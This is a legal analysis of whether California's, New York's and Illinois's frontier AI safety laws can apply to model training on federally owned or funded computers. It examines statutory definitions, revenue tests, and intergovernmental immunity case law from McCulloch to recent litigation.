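# Can State Frontier AI Laws Reach Federal Computing? Intergovernmental Immunity, National Laboratories and Public Universities

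## Which state AI laws and which federal computers are at issue?

Frontier AI laws are state statutes that impose safety and disclosure duties on whoever trains the most compute-intensive AI models. California and New York have passed such laws. The US federal government owns, hosts or pays for some of the largest computers in the country, and at least a few could train a model large enough to be covered. The Constitution limits states' power to regulate the federal government, so it is unclear how far these duties extend to federal computers.

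Suppose a large AI company carries out a training run (the long computation that sets a model's weights, its internal numbers) in its own data center in California, and staff at a national laboratory, a federally owned research site, carry out an identical one an hour's drive away. The company must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state, and it faces a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. The laboratory may have to meet all, some or none of these requirements, depending on who owns the computer, who employs the people running it and whose model they are training. No court has yet applied a frontier AI law to a federal computer.

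### The three laws

SB 1047 was the first of these bills and the most demanding. State senator Scott Wiener wrote it, and both houses of the legislature passed it in late August 2024. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) and whose computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. Before training began, the developer would have had to secure the model against theft, build the ability to shut it down completely and write a safety protocol. The bill would have barred the developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. From 2026, it would have required the developer to hire an outside auditor every year.

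The Attorney General could sue. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or put public safety in imminent danger, the penalty could be up to 10 percent of the market cost of the training compute, or up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. For the cheapest training run the bill covered, those maximums were about $10 million and $30 million.

SB 1047's duties on operators of large computing clusters matter more for federal machines than they did in the public debate over the bill. These duties applied even if someone else was doing the training. The bill required operators to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model, and to be able to cut them off. A laboratory that only lent out its machine could therefore have faced a state duty, if the bill's definition of "person" included the laboratory. The later laws dropped these duties. *Toward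 a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that SB 53 and the RAISE Act bind only model developers, so owning the hardware does not by itself create a duty under either law.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he warned of a "false sense of security" because the bill covered only large and expensive models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

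A year later to the day, Newsom signed a lighter bill from the same senator. SB 53 kept the 10^26 line and dropped the price test. In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier model is a foundation model (a general-purpose model that learns from broad data and adapts to many tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 operations, and any later fine-tuning counts toward the total. The duties come in two tiers:

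- A *frontier developer* is a "person" who has trained such a model or started to. It must publish a short transparency report when it deploys a new one and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. It may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, which means, roughly, the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Nor may it punish safety staff who report such a danger.
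- A *large frontier developer* had, with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. It must also write, publish and obey a safety framework, and send the state regular summaries, by default every three months, of the catastrophic risks it finds in its own internal use of its models.

Only the Attorney General can seek the civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation, and only a large frontier developer can incur it. A smaller frontier developer has duties under the act but faces no civil penalty for breaching them, although an employee who suffers retaliation can go to court. The act defines "deploy" as giving a model to a third party to use. So even if the act bound a laboratory that built a frontier model only for its own scientists, the laboratory would owe no transparency report, though it would still have to report incidents.

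Those incidents are a narrow class. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack that drew attention in 2026. The law's wording suggests why, since loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only when it causes death or bodily injury. Newsom has since told state agencies to draw up recommendations on mandatory independent verification, embedded auditors and kill switches, in an executive order of September 18, 2026 described in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). A shutdown order would interfere with a federal laboratory far more than a requirement to post a document on a website, so federal immunity would matter more if California adopted such measures.

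Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would rewrite it. She signed the rewrite, called a chapter amendment, on March 27, 2026. The law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists what was removed: a $100 million compute test, a yearly outside audit, a ban on deploying unreasonably risky models, and penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Older summaries of the RAISE Act still describe these provisions, which are no longer law.

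The text that replaced them, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, takes most of its definitions from SB 53 almost word for word but is stricter in places. A frontier developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California allows 15 days. A large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement naming its owners and contacts, and must pay a share of the regulator's costs. The regulator is a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can write further reporting rules. No California agency has that power under SB 53. The Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. *S. 8828* has no whistleblower provisions.

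New York's act also covers a frontier model only if at least some of its development, deployment or operation happens in the state, so the act applies to a developer that trains a model in Tennessee and offers it in New York. SB 53 has no such clause, and Cooley notes that California courts generally presume that state law does not apply outside the state.

Under the codified version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), the RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The state's new office opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026, and a week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

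| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act as amended (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Vetoed September 29, 2024 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Threshold | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute | More than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | Same as SB 53 |
| Main duties | Shutdown ability, safety protocol, yearly audit, no release at unreasonable risk | Safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports in 15 days, whistleblower protection | Safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports in 72 hours, disclosure statement and fee |
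| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General; Office of Emergency Services receives reports | Attorney General; Department of Financial Services office receives reports |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |

Illinois has joined California and New York, bringing the number of states with frontier laws in place to three, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). CSIS notes that the Illinois act, SB 315, requires outside evaluation, which California and New York leave optional.

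### What counts as federal computing

"Federal compute" covers at least four arrangements, which differ in the ways that would matter to a court.

The simplest case is a computer that a federal agency both owns and runs, such as those at NASA's supercomputing facility at Ames Research Center in Silicon Valley. Support contractors work there, but NASA runs the center and decides what the computers do.

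Contractors run most of the big federal machines. They manage 16 of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories day to day. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, belongs to the federal government, which bought it mainly to simulate nuclear weapons. Its operators work for Lawrence Livermore National Security, a company whose partners include the engineering firm Bechtel and the University of California. If they trained a frontier model on it, California could argue that a private company had done the training.

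A newer model puts company hardware on a federal site. In October 2025 the Energy Department announced a partnership with the chipmaker AMD for machines at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, beginning with one called Lux. Under the terms described at the time, the department hosts the computers, the companies supply the equipment and the capital, and both sides share the computing time. The same racks might then run a government model one month and a commercial one the next. (Oak Ridge is itself a contractor-operated laboratory, so these categories can overlap.)

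Finally, some university machines run on federal grant money. One is DeltaAI, a National Science Foundation project at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. The university runs it, its staff are not federal employees, and the federal connection is mostly financial.

### Could such a machine cross the line?

The threshold counts total operations, which equal speed multiplied by time. A machine that sustains 10^19 operations a second needs 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, to reach the threshold of 10^26.

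El Capitan is in that range for AI training, which can use arithmetic of 16 bits or fewer. It has roughly 44,500 AMD MI300A processors, and AMD's specifications give each a peak of about 980 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a total of 4.4 × 10^19. A training run would have to use about 23 percent of that peak to sustain 10^19 operations a second, and well-tuned large runs often do better. El Capitan's best-known speed is lower, about 1.8 × 10^18 operations a second. It comes from the benchmark that ranks supercomputers, which uses the 64-bit arithmetic that physics simulations need for precision and that the chips perform much more slowly. At that speed, 10^26 operations would take about 21 months.

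SB 53 and the RAISE Act both count "integer or floating-point operations" without specifying a precision, so a 16-bit operation counts the same as a 64-bit one. But both laws require the computing to produce a foundation model. Four months of weapons simulation on El Capitan would therefore create no duties under either law, even if it could run at the faster 16-bit rate and pass 10^26 operations.

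Livermore's main weapons computer could reach the threshold in about a third of a year, though that doesn't mean the laboratory plans to use it this way. DeltaAI would need more than five years even at full speed, because its peak is around 6 × 10^17 operations a second at 16-bit precision. On current hardware, the question therefore matters for the national laboratories and for companies on federal sites. It matters much less for a typical grant-funded cluster, unless a university fine-tunes a model that someone else has already trained close to the threshold or past it. Both statutes add the developer's later modifications to the operations that went into the "preceding foundation model," but it is not obvious from the text how much of that total counts toward a developer who starts from someone else's model.

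### Immunity, preemption and the right to sue

The Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution makes federal law prevail over state law. Lawyers derive several defenses from the clause or associate them with it, and people often confuse these defenses with one another.

*Intergovernmental immunity* bars states from regulating the federal government directly and from discriminating against it or those it deals with. Courts derive it from the Supremacy Clause, so it applies even if Congress has never legislated on the subject. Congress can waive the immunity, but only clearly.

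*Preemption* occurs when a federal law displaces a state law. It depends on what Congress, or an agency acting with its authority, has enacted, and it can protect private companies as well as government offices. The White House has urged Congress to preempt state AI laws, but Congress has not enacted a general statute that does so.

*Sovereign immunity* protects a government from being sued without its consent. Whether the government had to obey the law is a separate question.

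Mail delivery can illustrate intergovernmental immunity, preemption and sovereign immunity. If a state required every delivery driver to pass a state exam, intergovernmental immunity would prevent it from enforcing that rule against a Postal Service driver as a condition of carrying the mail, even if Congress had never mentioned exams. A private courier's driver would not have that immunity. But a federal statute bars states from regulating trucking companies' prices, so preemption would invalidate a state cap on the courier's rates. If the mail van hit a pedestrian, the pedestrian could sue the United States only because Congress has consented to such suits in the Federal Tort Claims Act. Without that consent, sovereign immunity would bar the suit even if the postal worker had driven negligently.

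## Do the state laws cover government bodies on their own terms?

If California or New York tried to enforce its frontier AI law over a federal training run, a judge would first decide whether the statute covers whoever trained the model. If it doesn't, the judge wouldn't need to consider any of these defenses, because courts generally avoid constitutional questions when they can decide a case on narrower grounds. But protection that comes only from a statute's wording is less secure than constitutional immunity, because a state legislature can change the statute's definitions but can't repeal the immunity.

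SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act all define a developer as a kind of "person," so much depends on that word.

### Who is a "person"?

The California Legislature defined "person" in SB 1047 with a list that included individuals, companies, corporations and limited liability companies and ended with "any other nongovernmental organization or group of persons acting in concert." The New York State Senate used an identical list in the amended RAISE Act.

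The word "other" implies that everything earlier in the list is nongovernmental too. An agency such as NASA or the Energy Department is therefore outside both definitions. A federally owned corporation such as the Tennessee Valley Authority, which sells electricity, is probably outside them too. California can expressly include such bodies in a statute. One of its fee-collection statutes, reproduced in the state tax department's *Business Taxes Law Guide* (CDTFA, 2025), defines "person" to include government corporations and, as far as the law permits, the United States and its agencies.

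The list also includes individuals, so the RAISE Act, read literally, could make a NASA scientist who starts a training run a frontier developer even though NASA isn't one. A court would more likely treat the run as the agency's own act. In any case, the scientist would face no civil penalty, because only developers with more than $500 million in revenue can incur one.

SB 53 is harder to interpret. It puts its duties on a "person" but does not define the word. Most of the act is in the Business and Professions Code, which begins with definitions that apply throughout the code. *2007 California Business and Professions Code General Provisions* (California Legislature, 2007) defines "board," "county" and "oath," but not "person." *General Guidance in Reading the Business and Professions Code* (Micheli, 2022) lists no such definition either, but it covers only selected provisions. Individual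 chapters supply their own definitions. The franchise chapter, for example, lists private bodies (California Legislature, *CA Bus & Prof Code § 20008*, 2016), but that list does not apply to SB 53's chapter. So there appears to be no general definition, and a court would have to rely on rules of interpretation.

SB 53's whistleblower rules are in a different code, the Labor Code, which does have a general definition of "person." But those rules borrow the term "frontier developer" from the Business and Professions Code, and it isn't clear which code's meaning of "person" a court would apply to it.

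### The rule that general words do not bind governments

Under a long-standing rule of interpretation, a statute's general words don't cover government bodies unless the legislature expressly includes them. Justice Corrigan (2024) restated the rule for a unanimous California Supreme Court in *Stone v. Alameda Health System*. Two hospital workers had sued a public hospital authority over missed meal and rest breaks. The duty to provide breaks applied to any "person" who employed workers, and the court held that the authority wasn't a "person" as the Labor Code defines the word. The definition lists associations, partnerships, companies and similar private bodies. Corrigan also pointed out that the code introduces this list with "means," which normally makes a list complete, rather than "includes," which normally leaves it open. SB 1047 and the RAISE Act also use "means."

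California's version of the canon protects a government body only if applying the statute would infringe the body's sovereign powers. Otherwise, according to the California Supreme Court's *Wells v. One2One Learning* (2006), courts presume that "persons" include public bodies unless the legislature appears to have intended otherwise. In a 1941 case that *Wells* discusses, a public water district in Marin County had to obey a state order to move its pipeline. The statute allowed such orders against any "person," and the order applied to the district even though the statute's definition of that word listed only private entities.

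Evidence of what the legislature wanted can override both the canon and the exception. *Wells* concerned California's False Claims Act, which punishes "persons" who defraud the state. Students had sued online schools, and the school districts that chartered them, for allegedly collecting public money without teaching anyone. The court held that the districts weren't "persons" because the act's list of persons used words usually associated with private bodies, and legislators had deleted references to districts, counties and the state from an early draft. The justices added that triple damages would take money from educating children, which is the districts' core work and one of the state's sovereign functions.

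The US Supreme Court applies a similar presumption to federal statutes. *Wells* summarizes two of the Court's decisions on the federal False Claims Act. In *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. United States ex rel. Stevens* (2000), the Court presumed that "person" doesn't include a sovereign and held that private plaintiffs couldn't use the act against states. In *Cook County v. United States ex rel. Chandler* (2003), it held that counties were "persons" because the word has traditionally covered corporations, including municipal ones. The Court applied the presumption to a federal agency in *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service* (2019), holding that the Postal Service was not a "person" that could use certain procedures for challenging patents.

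Those decisions would have limited influence here because they interpret acts of Congress. A federal judge interpreting SB 53 would follow the California Supreme Court on what California's statutes mean. In *Wells*, that court found that the two false-claims decisions had little relevance because California uses different presumptions.

Under the California cases, the question is whether SB 53 contains signs that the legislature meant to leave federal agencies out. There are several:

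- The act gives way to certain contracts "between a federal government entity and a frontier developer." That wording treats the two as separate parties.
- The legislature's findings describe "industry actors" and the burden on "smaller companies." The act's reporting rules mention the federal government only as a body to which state officials may pass incident reports.
- A test based on gross revenue suits a business much better than an agency.
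- California names the United States when it wants to cover it. Besides the fee-collection statute, *Wells* cites a water-quality law whose definition of "person" expressly includes the United States.

California's two main replies would be that the act tells courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, and that Senator Wiener used the word "nongovernmental" in SB 1047 but left it out of SB 53, which might suggest a wider reach. The omission is weaker evidence than the deletion in *Wells*, which happened within a single bill, whereas SB 53 was a new bill that dropped most of SB 1047. The definition may have been dropped with the rest.

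Even if a court found the evidence balanced, the sovereign-powers exception would probably not help California. *Stone* and *Wells* both concerned the state's own public bodies, but it would be odd for a court to protect a school district's sovereign functions and not those of the United States. The better reading is that SB 53 excludes federal agencies, though less clearly than the RAISE Act does.

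### Private operators are probably covered

The definitions cover the company that runs an agency's laboratory, even though they exclude the agency itself. Lawrence Livermore National Security, for example, is a limited liability company, which New York's list includes by name. SB 53 has no list, but a private company is a "person" in any ordinary legal sense, and no canon of construction excludes it from general statutory language.

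*Wells* is a close comparison. The court held that the False Claims Act did not cover the school districts but did cover the charter schools and the companies that operated them, even though the schools were part of the public school system, took all eligible students and ran on tax money. A later correction, the California Supreme Court's *Wells v. One2One* (2006), limits the holding to "the charter schools in this case, and their operators," and the case involved no federal body. Still, a laboratory operator would need a better argument than that its work is public and the government pays for it.

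### Who trained the model?

Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a person is a frontier developer only if it "has trained, or initiated the training of," a frontier model. Suppose the Energy Department orders a frontier model for weapons research, and Livermore's operator assembles the data, writes the code and starts the job on El Capitan.

On the most natural reading, the operator has trained the model, because its employees did the work. The definition also requires that the person "has used, or intends to use" the necessary computing power, which describes the operator even though the government owns the machine. The phrase about initiating seems designed to cover a developer that is still training a model, so that the duties apply before training ends.

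The operator could answer that the department "initiated the training" by ordering it and that a contractor following instructions is not the developer. SB 1047 left less room for this argument because it defined the developer as whoever "performs the initial training." But even if the department initiated the run, the operator may also have trained the model, and neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act limits a model to one developer. If the department isn't a "person," the operator could be the only developer the state can reach.

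The answer depends on who does which work. At NASA's Ames center, the agency's own staff might design and launch a run while a support contractor keeps the machine working. The contractor then resembles a cloud provider, which supplies computing but doesn't train its customers' models. If the contractor's engineers built and launched the model, the contractor would look much more like Livermore's operator. If a company's engineers submitted the job on a machine such as Lux at Oak Ridge, the company would probably be the developer. If a company and a laboratory operator build a model together, New York could also argue that they form a "joint venture" or a "group of persons acting in concert," both of which are on its list.

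### The $500 million test

Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the revenue test determines whether an operator needs a safety framework and whether the state can penalize it at all.

Neither law defines "gross revenues," and the phrase fits federal agencies badly. An appropriation is money that Congress allows an agency to spend, not money the agency earns from sales. Some federal bodies, including the Tennessee Valley Authority, do have earnings, but those earnings would matter only if a court first decided that the body was a "person."

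It is harder to say whether a laboratory operator meets the revenue threshold. The Energy Department typically reimburses the operator for the cost of running the laboratory and also pays it a much smaller fee. Suppose an operator receives $2 billion in reimbursed costs and a $40 million fee. If both amounts count, its gross revenue is $2.04 billion, about four times the threshold. If only the fee counts, its gross revenue is 8 percent of the threshold.

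The word "gross" favors the larger figure, because it normally means revenue before subtracting costs. The operator could respond that the $2 billion was federal money it spent on the government's behalf. Accounting rules give that argument some support, since a business acting as an agent generally records only its fee or commission as revenue. No court has decided how the test applies to a reimbursed contractor.

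Whatever the answer to that question, the operator may pass the revenue threshold because of its affiliates. Both laws add the revenue of any person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. Honeywell took over Sandia National Laboratories in 2017 through a wholly owned subsidiary. Such a subsidiary would pass $500 million on its parent's revenue alone, however small its own fee.

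The answer is less clear for a consortium such as Livermore's operator, which has several partners, because neither law defines "control." If Bechtel can direct the company, Bechtel's revenue counts and the operator is well over the threshold. If no partner can act without the others, the operator could argue that none of them controls it and so none is its affiliate. California might reply that the partners control it jointly. The text supports either position, and the outcome would probably depend on the company's internal agreements.

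The Energy Department might be an operator's affiliate, since the government may direct much of what the operator does. New York's text rules this out, because an affiliate must be a "person." Under SB 53, the answer depends on the meaning of "person," which the law does not define.

Timing could also matter, because the test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year. A newly formed company that gets a laboratory contract from the department may have had no revenue in the year before it took over. Unless an affiliate was already above the threshold, the company wouldn't count as a large frontier developer until the following January.

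### Lawful activity of the federal government

The definitions of catastrophic risk in SB 53 and the RAISE Act exclude a risk from "lawful activity of the federal government." SB 1047's definition of critical harm had no such exclusion.

Legislators would have good reason to want the exclusion. One type of catastrophic risk is a model that gives expert-level help in creating a nuclear weapon, and much of Livermore's job is helping to design and maintain nuclear weapons. Without the exclusion, a model that did this work as intended could count as a catastrophic risk.

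The exclusion removes certain risks from the definition. It doesn't exempt a developer from the law, and several duties have nothing to do with catastrophic risk:

| Duty | What the exclusion changes |
|---|---|
| Safety framework and summaries of risks from internal use | The large frontier developer can leave out risks from lawful federal activity but must still address others |
| Ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Statements about the excluded risks are outside this ban |
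| Incident reports | The developer must still report a theft of model weights or a loss of control that causes death or injury |
| Basic transparency report on deployment | Nothing |
| New York's disclosure statement and fee | Nothing |

Suppose a foreign spy stole the weights of Livermore's model and used them to help build a bomb. The risk of such a theft doesn't come from lawful activity of the federal government, so a large frontier developer would still have to address it in its framework. Both laws let a developer remove national security information from documents it publishes, as long as it describes and justifies the redaction where it safely can. That permission doesn't clearly extend to the incident reports and risk summaries that a developer sends to the state.

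A contractor might also dispute what counts as an activity "of" the federal government. If Livermore's operator uses a model to carry out the Energy Department's weapons program, it can argue that the program is the department's, even if the operator's employees are the ones using the model. A state could answer that the legislature wrote "of" and not "on behalf of," and that the operator is a private company. The operator has the better argument for work the department specifically directs, but a weaker one for research the operator's own scientists choose. The word "lawful" is also a problem, because a state court might have to decide whether a federal program was legal before deciding whether a developer had to plan for the risk.

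The exclusion for federal activity doesn't necessarily mean that the AI laws otherwise cover federal bodies. It has a purpose even if no agency is a developer, because it spares a private company that sells its model to the Pentagon from having to treat the Pentagon's lawful use of it as a catastrophic risk. The California Supreme Court rejected a similar inference in *Wells*. An advocacy group argued that the False Claims Act must cover government bodies in general because it exempted certain public officials from some suits. The court replied that the officials needed the exemption because they were natural persons, whom the act plainly covered.

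### Illinois and the other laboratory states

Illinois matters here because it hosts two national laboratories, Fermilab and Argonne, the latter of which has one of the largest federal supercomputers, Aurora. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The act closely follows the California and New York definitions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

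The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* supports that description. Its list of "persons" ends with the same phrase about nongovernmental organizations. It covers anyone who "trains, or initiates the training of," a frontier model, uses the same $500 million test and excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. The act therefore does not cover federal agencies, for the same reason that New York's does not. It lacks New York's exemption for academic research and California's exception for conflicting federal contracts.

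UChicago Argonne, a limited liability company that the University of Chicago set up, operates Argonne. The company fits the act's list of "persons," and if the university controls it, the university's revenue would put it far above the $500 million threshold. If it trained a frontier model, the act's wording would make it a large frontier developer. Its first violation could then cost it as much as $1 million, and any later one as much as $3 million.

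Illinois's yearly outside audit would intrude on a laboratory more than anything in the California or New York laws. Both the audit and the publication of a safety framework become mandatory in 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may protect national security by banning notes and copies or by making the auditor work on site, but the audit provision doesn't expressly allow it to withhold classified material. An operator that trained a model on classified data might be unable to comply with both the audit requirement and federal secrecy rules.

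Six of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories are in California, New York and Illinois, which Levi and colleagues count as the only states with frontier AI laws as of July 2026. By that count, Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Los Alamos and Sandia's main site in New Mexico are not subject to a frontier AI law of their own state. New York's RAISE Act could still apply to a laboratory's operator if someone deploys or runs the operator's model in New York.

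## Why can a state not regulate a federal agency that trains a model?

A legislature could extend its definitions to federal agencies with a short amendment. Suppose New York adds "any department or agency of the United States" to its list of persons. To get around the revenue test, it also counts any agency that spends more than $500 million a year as a large frontier developer. NASA's own staff then train a frontier model at Ames and let researchers in New York use it. On the text alone, NASA would owe every duty in the RAISE Act.

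New York still couldn't enforce those duties, because intergovernmental immunity bars a state from regulating the federal government directly. Applying that rule to an AI law is an inference from two centuries of Supreme Court decisions on other subjects, including bank notes, a mail truck and bags of fertilizer.

### Five Supreme Court cases

In 1818 Maryland taxed every bank in the state that its legislature had not chartered. The obvious target was the Baltimore branch of the Second Bank of the United States, which Congress had created two years earlier. The branch could either print its notes on stamped paper bought from the state or pay $15,000 a year. Its cashier, James McCulloch, did neither and was sued for the penalty.

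In *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), a unanimous Supreme Court held that Congress had the power to create the Second Bank of the United States and that Maryland had no power to tax it. Chief Justice John Marshall reasoned that a power to tax the bank was a power to destroy it, and that a state that could tax the bank could also tax the mail or the mint. He also argued that Marylanders could vote out legislators who taxed them too heavily, but people in other states, whom the bank also served, could not. His opinion still allowed Maryland to tax the bank's real estate on the same terms as everyone else's.

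A century later, Maryland arrested and fined a Post Office employee named Johnson for driving a mail truck toward Washington without a state license, which required passing an examination and paying three dollars. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction in *Johnson v. Maryland* (1920). Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes accepted driver testing in general but objected that Maryland had ordered a federal employee to stop work until a state official found him competent, when the Post Office had already decided that he was.

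Holmes also said that federal employees are not exempt from all state law while at work, a qualification states have relied on ever since. Where the federal government has set no rule, he suggested, they may have to follow general state rules that affect their work only incidentally, such as one on how to turn at a street corner.

In *Mayo v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court held that Florida could not make the United States pay an inspection fee before a federal program could go ahead. The Department of Agriculture was distributing fertilizer to Florida farmers under a soil conservation program. It refused to pay the fee, which Florida charged distributors, and the state's agriculture commissioner, Nathan Mayo, ordered the deliveries to stop. The Court ruled for the department even though the inspections protected farmers from fraud and private sellers had to pay too.

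On the same day in June 1976, the Court decided two pollution cases about how clearly Congress must state that it is giving up this immunity. In one, Congress had told federal facilities to comply with state air pollution "requirements" to the same extent as anyone else. Kentucky took that word to include its permits and told several federal sites, including Fort Knox and power plants of the Tennessee Valley Authority, to apply for them. The federal side agreed that Congress had required these sites to meet Kentucky's emission limits but denied that they needed the state's permission to operate.

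Kentucky's best argument was that its emission limits might achieve little without permits, which it used to find out who emitted what and to enforce the limits. But the Supreme Court held in *Hancock v. Train* (1976) that Congress had to clearly and unambiguously authorize state regulation of federal facilities. The word "requirements" in the Clean Air Act could mean just the emission limits and the deadlines for meeting them, and that ambiguity counted against Kentucky.

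In *EPA v. California* (1976), California and Washington wanted federal facilities to get state permits before discharging pollutants into their waters. The Court again found that Congress had not clearly authorized this. Congress amended both pollution statutes the following year to require the permits.

In both cases the Court started from the position that state pollution law did not bind a federal facility at all, then asked how much of that immunity Congress had waived. A court would start from the same position with NASA's model and, because no act of Congress subjects federal agencies to state frontier AI laws, would probably conclude that those laws do not bind NASA.

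### The two branches of the modern test

The Supreme Court's current statement of the rule comes from *United States v. Washington* (2022), which struck down a state workers' compensation law for people employed on a federal nuclear site. A state cannot enforce a law that either regulates the federal government directly or discriminates against it or its contractors.

Whether a state law discriminates against the federal government depends on how it treats comparable state or private bodies, so its exemptions matter a great deal. The rule against direct regulation requires no such comparison, and Maryland lost in *Johnson* even though its license rule applied to drivers in general.

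Bennett (2026) gives the fullest recent account of direct regulation in *United States v. California*, an opinion for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California and eight other western states. Under that opinion, a state law is a direct regulation if it controls how the government carries out governmental functions. It doesn't matter how slight the interference is or whether the activity is essential to the agency's work. An earlier Ninth Circuit decision that Bennett cites went further, holding that a direct regulation is invalid even if it requires no more than federal law already does.

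So New York could not defend its amended act by showing that NASA already published most of the required information. NASA could choose to send New York an incident report or post a safety framework, but the state could not require it to.

### The duties, one by one

Requiring a safety framework would involve the state deeply in an agency's internal decisions. Under the New York State Senate's text, the framework must describe how the developer uses its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house. It must also cover how the developer protects unreleased weights, who is responsible internally and how outside evaluators take part. The developer must then follow the framework, and the Attorney General can sue if it doesn't. If the law applied to NASA, a New York judge could decide whether a federal agency had followed its own procedures before using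 its own model. New York could reply that NASA would write the framework itself and could keep it modest, but the state would still choose the subjects it must cover and enforce what NASA wrote.

Federal agencies normally decide who outside the federal government learns of a failure in a federal system, and when. Incident reporting would also take that decision away from NASA. The agency would have to report an incident to New York within 72 hours and, if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's office could share the report it received with other governmental bodies at its discretion.

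New York's best case would be the basic transparency report, which covers details such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses. A judge might doubt that this interferes with NASA's work. But NASA would have to publish the report before or when it deployed the model, so the state would be placing a condition on a federal release. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, which could be sensitive for an agency. The Ninth Circuit recognizes no exception for small burdens, but its decisions do not bind the Second Circuit, which includes New York. Both courts must follow the Supreme Court's decisions.

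The disclosure statement comes closest to the license in *Johnson*. No large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement on file, and the state can charge $1,000 for each day one is missing. Maryland examined Johnson's competence, while New York asks mainly for names, addresses, owners and contacts, and nothing in the act suggests that its office could reject a developer as unsafe. A state lawyer could therefore call this registration rather than licensing. But the act enforces the filing with a ban on operating, and in both *Johnson* and *Hancock* the Court objected when a state forbade federal work until its conditions were met. The required disclosure of 5 percent owners also makes little sense for an agency such as NASA.

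The same section of the act makes large frontier developers pay proportional shares of the office's operating expenses and prohibits them from operating without "paying the required share." *Mayo* covers this almost exactly. Florida's fee also paid for a regulator with a sensible purpose, and the Court still held that the United States did not have to pay before carrying out its program. The assessment differs from the water bills that federal buildings routinely pay, a comparison New York might make, because an agency buys water to use it, whereas the assessment would make NASA pay to be supervised.

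If applied to a federal agency, New York's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk would let the state judge the truth of what the agency tells the public. SB 53's whistleblower rules would let California regulate how the United States treats its own employees, whom a federal whistleblower statute already protects.

Stricter laws would fail more clearly. If a state imposed SB 1047's shutdown requirement on NASA, it would be deciding what federal equipment must be able to do. Imposing the bill's release ban would mean deciding which federal models could be used, and imposing Illinois's outside audit would mean deciding who could inspect them.

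### Does it matter that the law binds everyone equally?

New York would probably answer that the amended act doesn't single anyone out, since it would apply to Google and NASA alike. *Johnson* itself allows for general rules that everyone follows. Federal drivers have to stop at red lights, for example. The state would probably also argue that if a public safety rule is fair for every company that trains a frontier model, an agency doing the same thing with the same risks should not be exempt.

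California made much the same argument in 2026 over two laws on how police officers identify themselves, and lost. The litigation is the best recent evidence of how courts would treat New York's version.

Governor Newsom signed both laws in September 2025, after masked federal agents carried out immigration raids in Los Angeles. The No Secret Police Act barred officers from covering their faces on duty, with some exceptions. According to the UNC School of Government's *Federal Court Enjoins California's Law* (2026), it applied to officers of cities, counties, the federal government and other states, but not to California state officers.

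The No Vigilantes Act required officers out of uniform to display their agency and a name or badge number while making arrests or controlling crowds. It expressly covered federal officers, and an officer who knowingly broke the rule could face a misdemeanor charge. The act also required every agency, including federal ones, to post a written identification policy. If an agency's policy met the act's terms, its officers could not be prosecuted under the act.

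The Justice Department sued on November 17, 2025. California held off enforcing the laws against federal agencies while the judge considered the case. In a court filing that Fox News quoted, the state argued that its rules affected federal law enforcement "only incidentally," borrowing the idea from *Johnson*.

On February 9, 2026, Judge Christina Snyder of the federal trial court in Los Angeles blocked the mask ban because it discriminated against federal agents, who had to show their faces while California Highway Patrol officers did not. The Daily Journal reported that she rejected the wider argument that the ban directly regulated the federal government. She let the identification rule stand. It had no such exemption for state officers, and in her view the government had not shown that its current identification practices were essential to its operations, so it had not shown that California's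 rule would interfere with or control those operations.

That approach would have helped a state with an AI law, because NASA would struggle to prove that keeping its safety framework private was essential to its research.

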